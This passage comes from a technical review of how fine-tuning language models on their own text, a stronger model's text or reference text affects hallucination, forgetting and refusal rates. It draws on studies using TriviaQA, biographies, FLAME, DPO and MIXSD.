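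A second test used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. To measure familiarity, they sampled 12 answers per question from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then compared three training sets:

- with the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar;
- with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead;
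- with the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen questions, its rate of declining did not depend on familiarity.

The random set is a control that rules out the possibility that a model becomes properly cautious just from seeing enough refusals. The refusals have to be on questions that this model can't answer, and a stronger generator will tend to refuse too few of those questions.

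### LLaMA 7B with labels from 7B or 13B

In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) directly compared training a model on targets based on its own knowledge with training it on targets based on a larger model's knowledge. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer TriviaQA questions without a document, and built a training set from each model's replies. If a reply contained one of the dataset's accepted answers, the training target was the correct answer. Otherwise it was "I don't know". They then trained one copy of the 7B model on each set.

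This is an unusual kind of distillation because every factual answer in both sets agrees with TriviaQA. Any false answers come from errors in TriviaQA itself, not from the generator. The wording hardly differs between the sets, and the main difference is which questions have "I don't know" as their target.

| Who answers the training question correctly | Target in the 7B set | Target in the 13B set |
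|---|---|---|
| Both models | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Only 13B | "I don't know" | Correct answer |
| Only 7B | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Wee and Baghdadi tested both copies on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs. After the fifth, the copy trained on its own labels gave 6,614 right answers and 426 wrong ones, and declined the rest. The copy trained on 13B's labels gave 7,475 right and 1,134 wrong. Precision among attempted answers was therefore

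6,614 / (6,614 + 426) = 93.9% for 7B's labels, and
7,475 / (7,475 + 1,134) = 86.8% for 13B's labels.

As a share of all the questions, however, the second copy answered more correctly, 42.7% against 37.7%.

Which is better depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. The larger model's labels bring 861 more right answers and 708 more wrong ones, so the two copies tie when

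861 − 708λ = 0, or λ ≈ 1.2.

The model's own labels are the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good (λ > 1.2). λ might be below 1.2 for a trivia game and would be far above it for a medical service.

The break-even figure moves a great deal between epochs.

| Epoch | 7B's labels: right / wrong | Precision | 13B's labels: right / wrong | Precision | Break-even λ |
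|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,205 / 675 | 91.4% | 8,390 / 1,168 | 87.8% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7,019 / 1,072 | 86.8% | 7,904 / 1,546 | 83.6% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7,362 / 704 | 91.3% | 7,495 / 1,459 | 83.7% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 7,016 / 643 | 91.6% | 7,887 / 2,150 | 78.6% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6,614 / 426 | 93.9% | 7,475 / 1,134 | 86.8% | 1.2 |

If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer (λ = 1), the 13B model's labels are better after epochs 1, 2 and 5, and the 7B model's labels are better after epochs 3 and 4. If it cancels out three (λ = 3), the 7B model's labels are better after every epoch. The 13B model's labels lead to more right and more wrong answers at every epoch, but the size of this trade-off varies. When training stops can matter as much as which model generates the labels. The copy trained on the 13B model's labels for five epochs has the same precision as the copy trained on the 7B model's labels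 for two, and it gives 456 more right answers.

Wee and Baghdadi say that their result confirms the knowledge-mismatch hypothesis. It does show that labels suited to a larger model make a smaller one attempt more questions and get more of them wrong. But the 13B set also contains fewer refusals, as they point out, and a model that attempts more questions will usually have lower precision because the extra ones are harder. At epoch 5, 55% of the net 1,569 extra attempts were right, far below the precision of either copy. The comparison has no control with an equal number of refusals, like Kang and colleagues' random set, so we can't tell whether the unfamiliar answers made the model worse at recognising what it knows or only made it more likely to answer.

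The procedure appears to use a single reply to decide whether the 7B model knows a fact, while Gekhman and colleagues used 170. Some questions that 7B missed were therefore probably MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. The correct answers from the 13B set may have helped the model use facts it already had, which could explain the extra right answers. The simple argument leaves out this possible benefit of the stronger generator.

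### Forgetting without a habit of guessing

More recent work suggests that some of the damage is not caused by guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 that were Unknown, then tested it on other facts it knew well.

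In the first epoch or two the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, there was no such fall. Two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown facts, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

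They found two ways to limit the loss. One was to update only some of the weights. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. When they updated only the attention layers, the small model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones.

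| Training on known and unknown facts | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with a penalty for drift | 93.4% | 90.8% |

This remedy is less reliable in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that updating all the attention weights in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still caused forgetting, so they had to train only one part of each attention layer.

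The other remedy lets the model learn the new facts but penalises it for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The training loss becomes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_drift(θ)

L_drift = average over tokens of τ² KL( softmax(z₀/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. z₀ and z are the scores that the earlier copy and the current model give to every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far the current probabilities q are from the earlier probabilities p, and is zero when they are equal. The temperature τ controls how much the less likely tokens count, and λ here is the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues took the earlier copy after one epoch of training on known facts and set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

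A model can still learn a fact under this penalty, as an invented example shows. Suppose the earlier copy is asked which country an unfamiliar town is in and gives Italy 60%, Spain 30% and Greece 10%, and the training answer is Greece. The task loss alone would push Greece towards 100% and the others towards 0%. With λ and τ both at 1, the total loss is lowest when each probability is halfway between its earlier value and its target, which gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and Spain 15%. Greece is now the top answer, and the other probabilities have changed as little as its increase allows.

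With the penalty, accuracy on the old facts ended only about two points below its peak. Penalizing changes to the weights instead worked much less well. Kaplan and colleagues call their method self-distillation, but the answers still came from outside the model and the earlier copy supplied only probabilities, so it is not self-training in the sense used here.

### Three explanations for the lost facts

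Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The behavioural explanation, which is Schulman's, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The capacity explanation is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The interference explanation is that learning a new fact disturbs old facts about things the model represents in a similar way.

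To test whether the damage comes from a habit of guessing or a shortage of room for new facts, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds train the model to answer questions whose answers it couldn't have known, so a habit of guessing should do equal damage with either. A shortage of room should do more damage as the number of facts grows, whatever the labels look like.

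The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, it lost 39 points on real facts it had known, but with identifiers it lost at most 4 points, however many there were. In a further test with 10,000 new places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each name with pieces of identifiers and measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new places were to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

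| New places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like labels | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table that pairs each subject's internal representation, or key k, with an answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old fact by

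change in score = (answer term) × (k_new · k_old)

The answer term depends on the new answer and the size of the step. The product k_new · k_old is large when the two keys are similar. Training a model on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, while training it on the same statement about Loc_fcfb46ee barely changes its answer for Milan.

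Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, had found similar damage in small models trained on invented biographies. Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models lost much of what they had stored about the old ones, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in only partly helped. The attention patterns stayed stable, and Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention layers, trained only to associate pairs of items. This favours interference as the explanation, because such a network has no conversational habits to pick up.

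However, a model in the identifier test could learn to guess only about strings that look like Loc_fcfb46ee, which would not affect its answers about Milan. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before training. Schulman's argument is mostly about questions that it couldn't, where the alternative to guessing is to say "I don't know". The experiment is good evidence that a general guessing habit did not cause the loss of known facts, but it did not measure whether the model had also become more likely to guess about unknown ones.

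### A run on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues also tried 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data from Alpaca. This was distillation in the usual sense, since InstructGPT generated the Alpaca data. InstructGPT is older than Qwen 2.5, but it very probably held more facts than a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The harm was smaller than in the controlled experiment. Accuracy on facts the model had known well started at 82.1%, rose to 86.9% after three epochs and fell to 79.5% after five. Kaplan and colleagues report the 7.4-point fall from the peak. The loss from the starting accuracy was 2.6 points, or about six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance. The model finished at 85.2% with the drift penalty and at 86.0% with attention-only training.

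Stopping after three epochs would have avoided the loss, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. No run trained Qwen on its own answers to the same instructions, so we don't know whether self-training would have kept more facts than distillation did.

### Which premises survive

When a stronger model writes training examples from memory, it probably includes facts that the model being trained does not know, and fine-tuning probably rewards that model for stating them. But a short training run may end before the model has learned many of these facts, in which case they seem to do little harm.

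The carry-over premise still holds for unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues' models answered these in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data, so training on a stronger model's confident answers should teach a model to invent answers confidently. For questions that the model could already answer, interference is the better explanation. It may also explain the errors that Gekhman and colleagues found on new kinds of question, since the name of a place can resemble the name of a company. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes both the new fact and the lesson in guessing.

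Both mechanisms are reasons to prefer self-training on checked answers when there is no document, since such answers contain hardly any new facts. But the two mechanisms cause different mistakes. A model that has learned to guess makes up a country for a town it has never come across, when it might otherwise have said that it didn't know. A model that suffers from interference would have answered the question about Milan anyway, but now answers Greece instead of Italy.

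## Open-ended answers: the model's own text against correct reference text

Most of the experiments on unknown facts used short questions with one right answer. A request for a biography lets the model choose which facts to include and when to stop, and training can change both choices. Several groups have compared training on the model's own answers to such requests with training on reference text that is nearly all correct, such as a Wikipedia introduction or a careful person's answer. The model's own answers were used either with their errors or with some of them removed.

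These experiments don't compare self-training with distillation, because reference text isn't model output. They are still relevant to distillation because better facts are the main advantage of a stronger generator when it writes from memory. If a model is less accurate after training on Wikipedia's text than after training on its own, then better facts alone don't make the stronger generator the better choice. That result wouldn't show that training on the stronger generator's text is also worse, because its text differs from Wikipedia's. Many of the facts it states are well known, and the smaller model has probably stored them too, whereas Wikipedia is full of minor dates and places. A stronger model can also write in whatever style the developer asks for, and it makes mistakes that Wikipedia doesn't.

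### FLAME and the human answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) started with the pretrained version of Llama-2 70B, Meta's 2023 model. It had only learned to continue text, so they put five sample biographies in the prompt to show it what to write. They then fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection.

For a second version, they showed the pretrained model five similar instructions with their human answers, then had it write ten answers to each instruction. A third version used the model's own answers for the 1,013 instructions that call for facts and human answers for the rest. The table gives results on biographies of 183 people. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's answers on 805 general instructions to those of the model trained on human answers.

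| Llama-2 70B | FActScore | Correct / false claims per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – |
| Tuned on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 50.0% |
| Tuned on its own answers | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 | 48.1% |
| Tuned on the mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 51.2% |

Much of the fall from 53.1 to 44.7 comes from longer biographies. After training on human answers, the model wrote about 48 claims per biography instead of 29, and most of the extra claims were false. The gap between the tuned models is easier to interpret because their biographies are closer in length. Training on the mixture instead of human answers gave 1.2 fewer correct claims and 7.3 fewer false ones per biography. Training only on the model's own answers made it slightly worse at following instructions, and the mixture avoided this.

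Training on the model's own answers raised the score from 38.6 to 42.0 on a second set of factual instructions but lowered it from 54.4 to 53.3 on a third. The self-trained model had ten different answers per instruction to learn from, while the model trained on human answers had one.

In a pilot with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues came closer to testing a better-informed generator. The pretrained model wrote biographies of 495 people from memory, then wrote another set with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. Retrieval made its writing much more accurate, raising the score on the test people from 39.1 to 55.4. But when they trained one copy of the model on each set and tested both without retrieved passages, the copy trained on the retrieval-assisted biographies scored 35.7, and the copy trained on those written from memory scored 37.9.

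Because the same model wrote both sets, they differ mainly in their facts, although some phrasing probably came from the passages. The 2.2-point gap is small given only 183 people and apparently one training run per set. Neither copy beat the untuned model's 39.1, so training on the model's own unchecked text did not help either. At test time, the trained model had no access to the passages its training answers relied on, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that will have them.

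The effect was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The score dropped to 23.5, with 35 false claims per biography, when the preferred answers were biographies written with retrieval and the rejected ones were the model's own. It rose to 41.6 when both answers came from the model's memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. In the first case, the preferred answers differed most reliably from the rejected ones by including details the model could not have recalled, so it probably learned to produce such details without the retrieved passages to draw on.

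### A second test of FLAME

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, repeated the comparison with Qwen 3 4B, a newer and much smaller model, again using Open Assistant. They compared five training sets by testing the resulting models on biographies of 500 people. The claims per prompt in the table are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Training text | Precision | Supported claims per prompt | False claims per prompt | Refusals in 500 |
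|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 36.0% | 10.1 | 18.0 | 4 |
| FLAME's mixture | 34.0% | 10.1 | 19.7 | 6 |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 7.3 | 10.0 | 6 |
| Human answers without low-confidence claims | 45.1% | 10.1 | 12.3 | 3 |
| Human answers without claims the model can't recall | 56.2% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 252 |

Training on FLAME's mixture was no better than training on plain human answers. Checking the model's own answers against Wikipedia helped, but the two methods with the highest precision started from human text. One of them deleted the claims to which Qwen itself assigned a low probability. The model trained on the resulting text produced as many supported claims as before and about a third fewer false ones.

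The other method tests Qwen's memory directly. A stronger model turns each claim into five questions, and Qwen answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. This method gave the highest precision, but the trained model declined to write half the biographies.

Becker and colleagues then kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed, and varied only the share of claims that Qwen could recall. Precision on biographies was 51.8% when the model could recall all the claims, 39.5% when it could recall half, and almost the same, 39.1%, when it could recall none. These results suggest that the source of a training answer matters less than whether the model already knows what the answer states.

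### Filtering by document and by probe

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* has the most systematic comparison. It tests chat versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama-2 7B on three kinds of text: biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The biography data covers 7,207 people for training and 932 for testing. The procedure has five steps.

1. The model writes ten biographies of each person. The competing reference text is the opening of the person's Wikipedia article.
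2. Mistral splits every text into single claims.
3. A filter removes some of the claims. The document filter uses MiniCheck, a small checking model, and keeps a claim if MiniCheck gives at least even odds that the Wikipedia article supports it. The internal probe is the small classifier mentioned earlier, which uses the model's activations at the end of a claim instead of a document.
4. The experimenters cut all versions of a text to the same number of claims.
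5. Llama 3 8B joins the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remain, the training target becomes a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the person.

Step 4 gives every version the same number of claims, because short answers tend to be more precise and the probe rejects more claims than the document filter does. Suppose Wikipedia's opening contains nine claims about our botanist, Ilse Brandvold, and the probe accepts four of them. From the model's own biography, the document filter accepts six claims and the probe accepts three. Every version then gets three claims, the smallest of these counts. As a control, another version keeps three of the model's own claims at random, whether or not they are true.

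The probe relies partly on external information, because it was trained on claims about 250 other people that MiniCheck had labelled using those people's Wikipedia articles. A developer would therefore still need some reference documents, though far fewer.

The table shows the precision of each model's answers after training.

| Subject and model | Untuned | Reference text | Reference text, probe | Own text, random claims | Own text, document filter | Own text, probe |
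|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
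| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The blank cell is a case where the probe rejected every claim in the reference text.

For biographies, fine-tuning Mistral on randomly chosen claims from its own text worked about as well as fine-tuning it on claims from Wikipedia. With either filter, the model's own text worked much better than Wikipedia's. Using the probe to choose among Wikipedia's claims, which were all true, also raised the score for that text from 54.9% to 66.9%. Part of that gain may come from leaving out the dates and places that open most Wikipedia biographies, since without the probe the experimenters used the first claims in each article.

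The random control still benefits from the filters, because they determine how many claims each text may have. If the filters pass few claims about a person, every version of the training text for that person is short, and if they pass none, every version is a refusal. This includes the reference version, which explains why a model trained on Wikipedia text declined 27% of the prompts even though everyone in the data has an article. Ordinary reference texts would not be shortened or replaced with refusals based on what the model knows, so training on them might give worse results than those in the table.

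The probe beat the document filter even though the text it selected for training was less accurate. MiniCheck found support for only 85.6% of the claims that the probe had passed for Mistral's biographies. The probe's advantage comes partly from its tendency to pass vaguer claims. Where the two filters disagreed, the claims that only the probe passed averaged 5.8 words, and those that only the document filter passed averaged 7.0. For the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe passed the claim that he published books, and only the document filter passed the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. A model that learns to write vaguer claims will make fewer mistakes but be less useful.

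In this experiment, MiniCheck filters the training text, labels the probe's examples and also grades the final answers. It agrees with human judgements on about 83% of claims, so a trained model could gain a few points by writing the sort of claim that MiniCheck wrongly accepts.

### When the model's own text loses

On the medical data, all three models did better after training on their own text than on reference text when the document filter was used, but two did worse when claims from their own text were chosen at random. Mistral reached 41.1% after training on its own random claims and 56.8% after training on reference text. Llama-2 also did worse with its own random claims, by about 8 points. Gemma did slightly better with them, but its scores after training on reference text varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

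Refusals may partly explain why the results differ from those for biographies. After training on random claims, Mistral declined 28.5% of the biographies but only 5.5% of the medical terms, so the limit on claims did less to keep it from writing about subjects where its knowledge was weak.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) reports a much smaller gap on a different set of medical questions. For four open models, training on reference answers gave 69% to 80% correct statements, and training on the model's own answers gave 68% to 78%. However, each of the model's own answers was the best of five attempts, which is a form of checking. On mathematics and programming, training on the model's own answers gave results 1 to 6 points worse.

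A check can also fail because it covers only part of the text. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and training reinforces the whole text if the final answer is right. Between a quarter and just over half of the reasoning sentences contained a falsehood. Atmakuru and Goyal turned these falsehoods into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the model picked them. Across six models, that rate rose by 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods in reinforced texts and by 0.17 points for falsehoods about questions outside the training set. The increase for falsehoods in reinforced texts was just as large when the model had gone on to retract them.

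### Transfer to other subjects

If filtered training teaches general caution, it should help with subjects outside the training data. *Factuality Finetuning* tests this by training on one kind of text and testing on the others. With the probe as the filter, Mistral's precision on biographies was 76.6% after training on biographies, 68.6% after training on plots, and 56.8% after training on medical terms. Training on biographies raised its precision on medical terms from 34.6% to 53.6%.

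The transfer was weaker for Llama-2, whose precision on plots was 46.4% after medical training and 47.4% without any training. Some of what carries over is a tendency to say less. For example, Mistral trained on plots declined to write 44.5% of the biographies.

The same researchers tested short TriviaQA questions, where refusals are easier to account for. After training on its own document-filtered answers, Mistral declined 19% of the questions and answered 72.9% of the rest correctly, which was 59% of all questions. After training on reference answers, it declined none and answered 44.2% correctly. Untuned Mistral got 68%. Llama-2 was also more accurate on attempted questions after training on its own answers (65.8%) than on reference answers (39.8%). But it declined 54% of the questions after training on its own answers, so it answered only 30% of the total correctly, less than after training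 on reference answers.

### Is a shorter, more precise answer better?

For the biographies, we can estimate what a reader receives from each prompt, including prompts that the model declines:

supported claims per prompt ≈ (1 − abstention rate) × claims per answer × precision

For untuned Mistral, this gives 0.988 × 63.1 × 0.296 ≈ 18 supported claims. The other 44 are unsupported. The table lists them as false, although some may be true but missing from Wikipedia. These counts are approximate because they are products of averages.

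| Mistral's biographies | Supported claims per prompt | False claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Reference text | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Own text, random claims | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Own text, document filter | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Own text, probe | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Training with the probe removed about 13 true claims and about 42 false ones. Under the scoring used earlier for trivia questions, which subtracts λ points for each error, the trained model scores higher whenever λ exceeds 12.8 / 42.2, or about 0.3. Most readers of a biography would set λ higher, since they can't tell which 18 of the 62 claims are true.

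The answer changes if the reader needs many facts. We can combine precision with recall, scored as before against a fixed number K of wanted facts, using their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At K = 10, F1 is about 0.46 for the untuned model and 0.65 for the model trained with the probe. At K = 20, the untuned model scores slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.41.

The comparison with random claims is less open to dispute. Both models write briefly, but the one trained with the probe makes more true claims and fewer false ones, so choosing the claims well is an improvement in itself. Whether shorter answers are better is a matter of taste. A developer who wants them could perhaps get them by asking the untuned model for a short biography, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

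Claim counts also overstate how much information some of the short answers contain. Two people rated the detail in 100 biographies written by the probe-trained Mistral on a scale from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy, and the average was 0.95. One biography rated 0 reads "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* lets developers choose how cautious to make a model. It trains the model on its own answers after either removing the wrong statements or replacing everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". Starting from a worse attempt makes the model more cautious. When a cautious Llama 3 70B was trained on four subjects at once, 87% of its statements were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of the statements needed, about half as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. Calculated from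 those averages, F1 was roughly 0.39, compared with 0.49 for ordinary fine-tuning, although less cautious settings usually scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can also lose errors without losing facts. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama-1 7B write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and used DPO to train it on every pair with different scores. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ to the same prompt, the loss is

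L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer now and before DPO, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this makes use of the bad answers too.

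They scored the answers in two ways. The first was FActScore, which checked claims against Wikipedia. In the second, which used no documents, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

| Llama-1 7B trained on its own samples | Biographies: correct / false | Medical answers: correct / false |
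|---|---|---|
| All samples, supervised | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| DPO, ranked by the model's confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 6.9 |

Ranking by FActScore removed more than two thirds of the false claims in biographies and slightly increased the number of correct ones. Human checkers also found that accuracy improved, from 58% before DPO to 85% after it. Ranking by confidence reduced the number of correct claims in biographies and improved medical answers only slightly. The 2024 conference version of *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* reports that the method's error rates were 53% lower in biographies and 50% lower in medical answers than those of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of the next model, Llama 2.

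The test covered only 59 well-known people, so the model had more correct facts to draw on than it would for the obscure people in other biography sets. Tian and colleagues also ran the method on Llama-2 7B, where false claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0 and correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1. Llama-1 had apparently written those training answers too, so this gain came from ranking an older model's text rather than the trained model's own.

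## Training text that differs from the model's own wording

In the biography experiments, Wikipedia's text differed from the model's own in both facts and wording, as a stronger model's text often does. But text can also differ in only one of these. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia and usually answers such questions with "The capital is" and a name. Training it on "Government sits in Canberra" would present a fact it has already learned in wording it rarely produces, while training it on "The capital is Orla", about an invented country, would present a new fact in its usual wording.

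The two answers have nearly the same perplexity. The table shows the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token (NLL), calculated from made-up probabilities.

| Answer | Probability of each token | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| The / capital / is / Orla | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.001 | 2.1 |
| Government / sits / in / Canberra | 0.01, 0.02, 0.6, 0.9 | 2.3 |

The two answers differ in which tokens are surprising, and the average doesn't show this. In the first answer, only the name is surprising, and the name is what the model needs to learn. The model learns nothing about Australia from the surprising tokens in the second answer.

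At each position, a fine-tuning step raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token, so less likely tokens get larger increases. The factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. Unusual wording therefore causes large updates even where there is no new fact to learn, and these updates may impair the model's other abilities. The perplexity blends in the television experiment could not test this, because the facts and questions changed along with the wording. Newer methods come closer to testing it by giving the model a fact from an outside source and having it write the text in its own words.

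### Mixing informed and uninformed wording

*MIXSD* (2026) describes one such method and tests it on facts about 50 invented people, places and other entities. The untuned model writes its own training text. At each position it proposes two candidates for the next token:

informed token ~ p( · | question, correct answer, text so far)

uninformed token ~ p( · | question, text so far)

The method picks the uninformed token with probability λ and the informed token with probability 1 − λ. It adds the chosen token to the text, and both of the next proposals continue from there. If λ is 0, the model only rewords the correct answer. With a higher λ, the text contains more of what the model would have written without the answer.

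Here is an invented example with λ = 0.3. The question is where Dara Venn works, and the correct answer is Korvath Mills.

| Text so far | Informed | Uninformed | Coin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara Venn | is | works | works |
| Dara Venn works | at | for | at |
| Dara Venn works at | Korvath | the | Korvath |
| Dara Venn works at Korvath | Mills | Industries | Mills |

If the coin had picked "the" in the third row, the text would probably have lost the fact. A program therefore checks each finished text, and the model gets up to ten more tries if the answer is wrong. The finished texts are then used for ordinary fine-tuning, with only the question in the prompt.

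The next table compares this with fine-tuning on short reference answers. All figures are percentages. The average covers five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and the last column shows the general-knowledge test, MMLU, alone.

| Model | Training text | New facts recalled | Correct with the fact in the prompt | Average of other tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0 | 84 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
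| | Reference answers | 100 | 96 | 43.2 | 68.1 |
| | Own rewording (λ = 0) | 99 | 97 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| | Mixed (λ = 0.3) | 94 | 99 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0 | 100 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| | Reference answers | 99 | 9 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
| | Own rewording (λ = 0) | 96 | 28 | 8.6 | 30.4 |
| | Mixed (λ = 0.3) | 100 | 75 | 39.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0 | 98 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| | Reference answers | 100 | 77 | 46.1 | 67.4 |
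| | Own rewording (λ = 0) | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| | Mixed (λ = 0.3) | 99 | 95 | 70.0 | 68.0 |

Qwen3-4B learned the facts equally well from either kind of text, but its average on the other tests fell to 43.2% with reference answers and only to 76.4% with its own rewording. Nearly all of that advantage was in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 23.4% after the reference answers and 91.5% after its own rewording. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two scores were almost equal, and both were about nine points below the untuned model's.

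The shortness of the reference answers, rather than their wording, may have hurt performance in mathematics. After training on them, the 1.7B model answered 96% of the problems in a mathematics competition without showing any working. It sometimes answered unrelated questions with names from the training data, such as "Ormavel Valley" for a sum. When Qwen3-4B reworded the reference answers, the share of tokens to which it gave a probability below about 1 in 3,000 fell from 28% to 5%. But the number of such tokens rose from 572 to 1,075, because the reworded answers were about ten times as long. Short reference answers also represent distillation poorly, because a stronger model can explain its answers at length too. Long answers with the same facts in a stronger model's words would have been a fairer baseline.

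The size of the update doesn't explain the damage well either. With mixed text, Qwen3-4B's weights moved further than with reference answers (a squared distance of 63.5 instead of 28.2), yet its average on the other tests fell by 8 points instead of 39. What mattered more was which weights moved, measured by

R = (Σ FᵢΔᵢ² / Σ Δᵢ²) / F̄

where Δᵢ is the change in weight i, Fᵢ is how sensitive the model's predictions on the old tests are to that weight, and F̄ is the average of Fᵢ. An R above 1 means that training moved the sensitive weights more than the rest. Across 45 saved copies of Qwen3-4B, the loss of old abilities had a correlation of 0.82 with R and 0.02 with the squared distance. A strong push is therefore harmful mainly when it lands on weights that other abilities depend on.

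With Qwen3-1.7B, pure rewording averaged 8.6%, worse than the 14.3% for reference answers, and only the mixed text helped. The reason is unclear. About 13% of the tokens in its rewording were still very surprising, compared with 5% for the 4B model, but the 8B model's rewording had 12% and did little damage. Another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, recalled 28% of the facts after training on its own rewording and 98% after training on reference answers. A very small model may not reword facts in a form it can learn from.

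### Damage to answering from supplied facts

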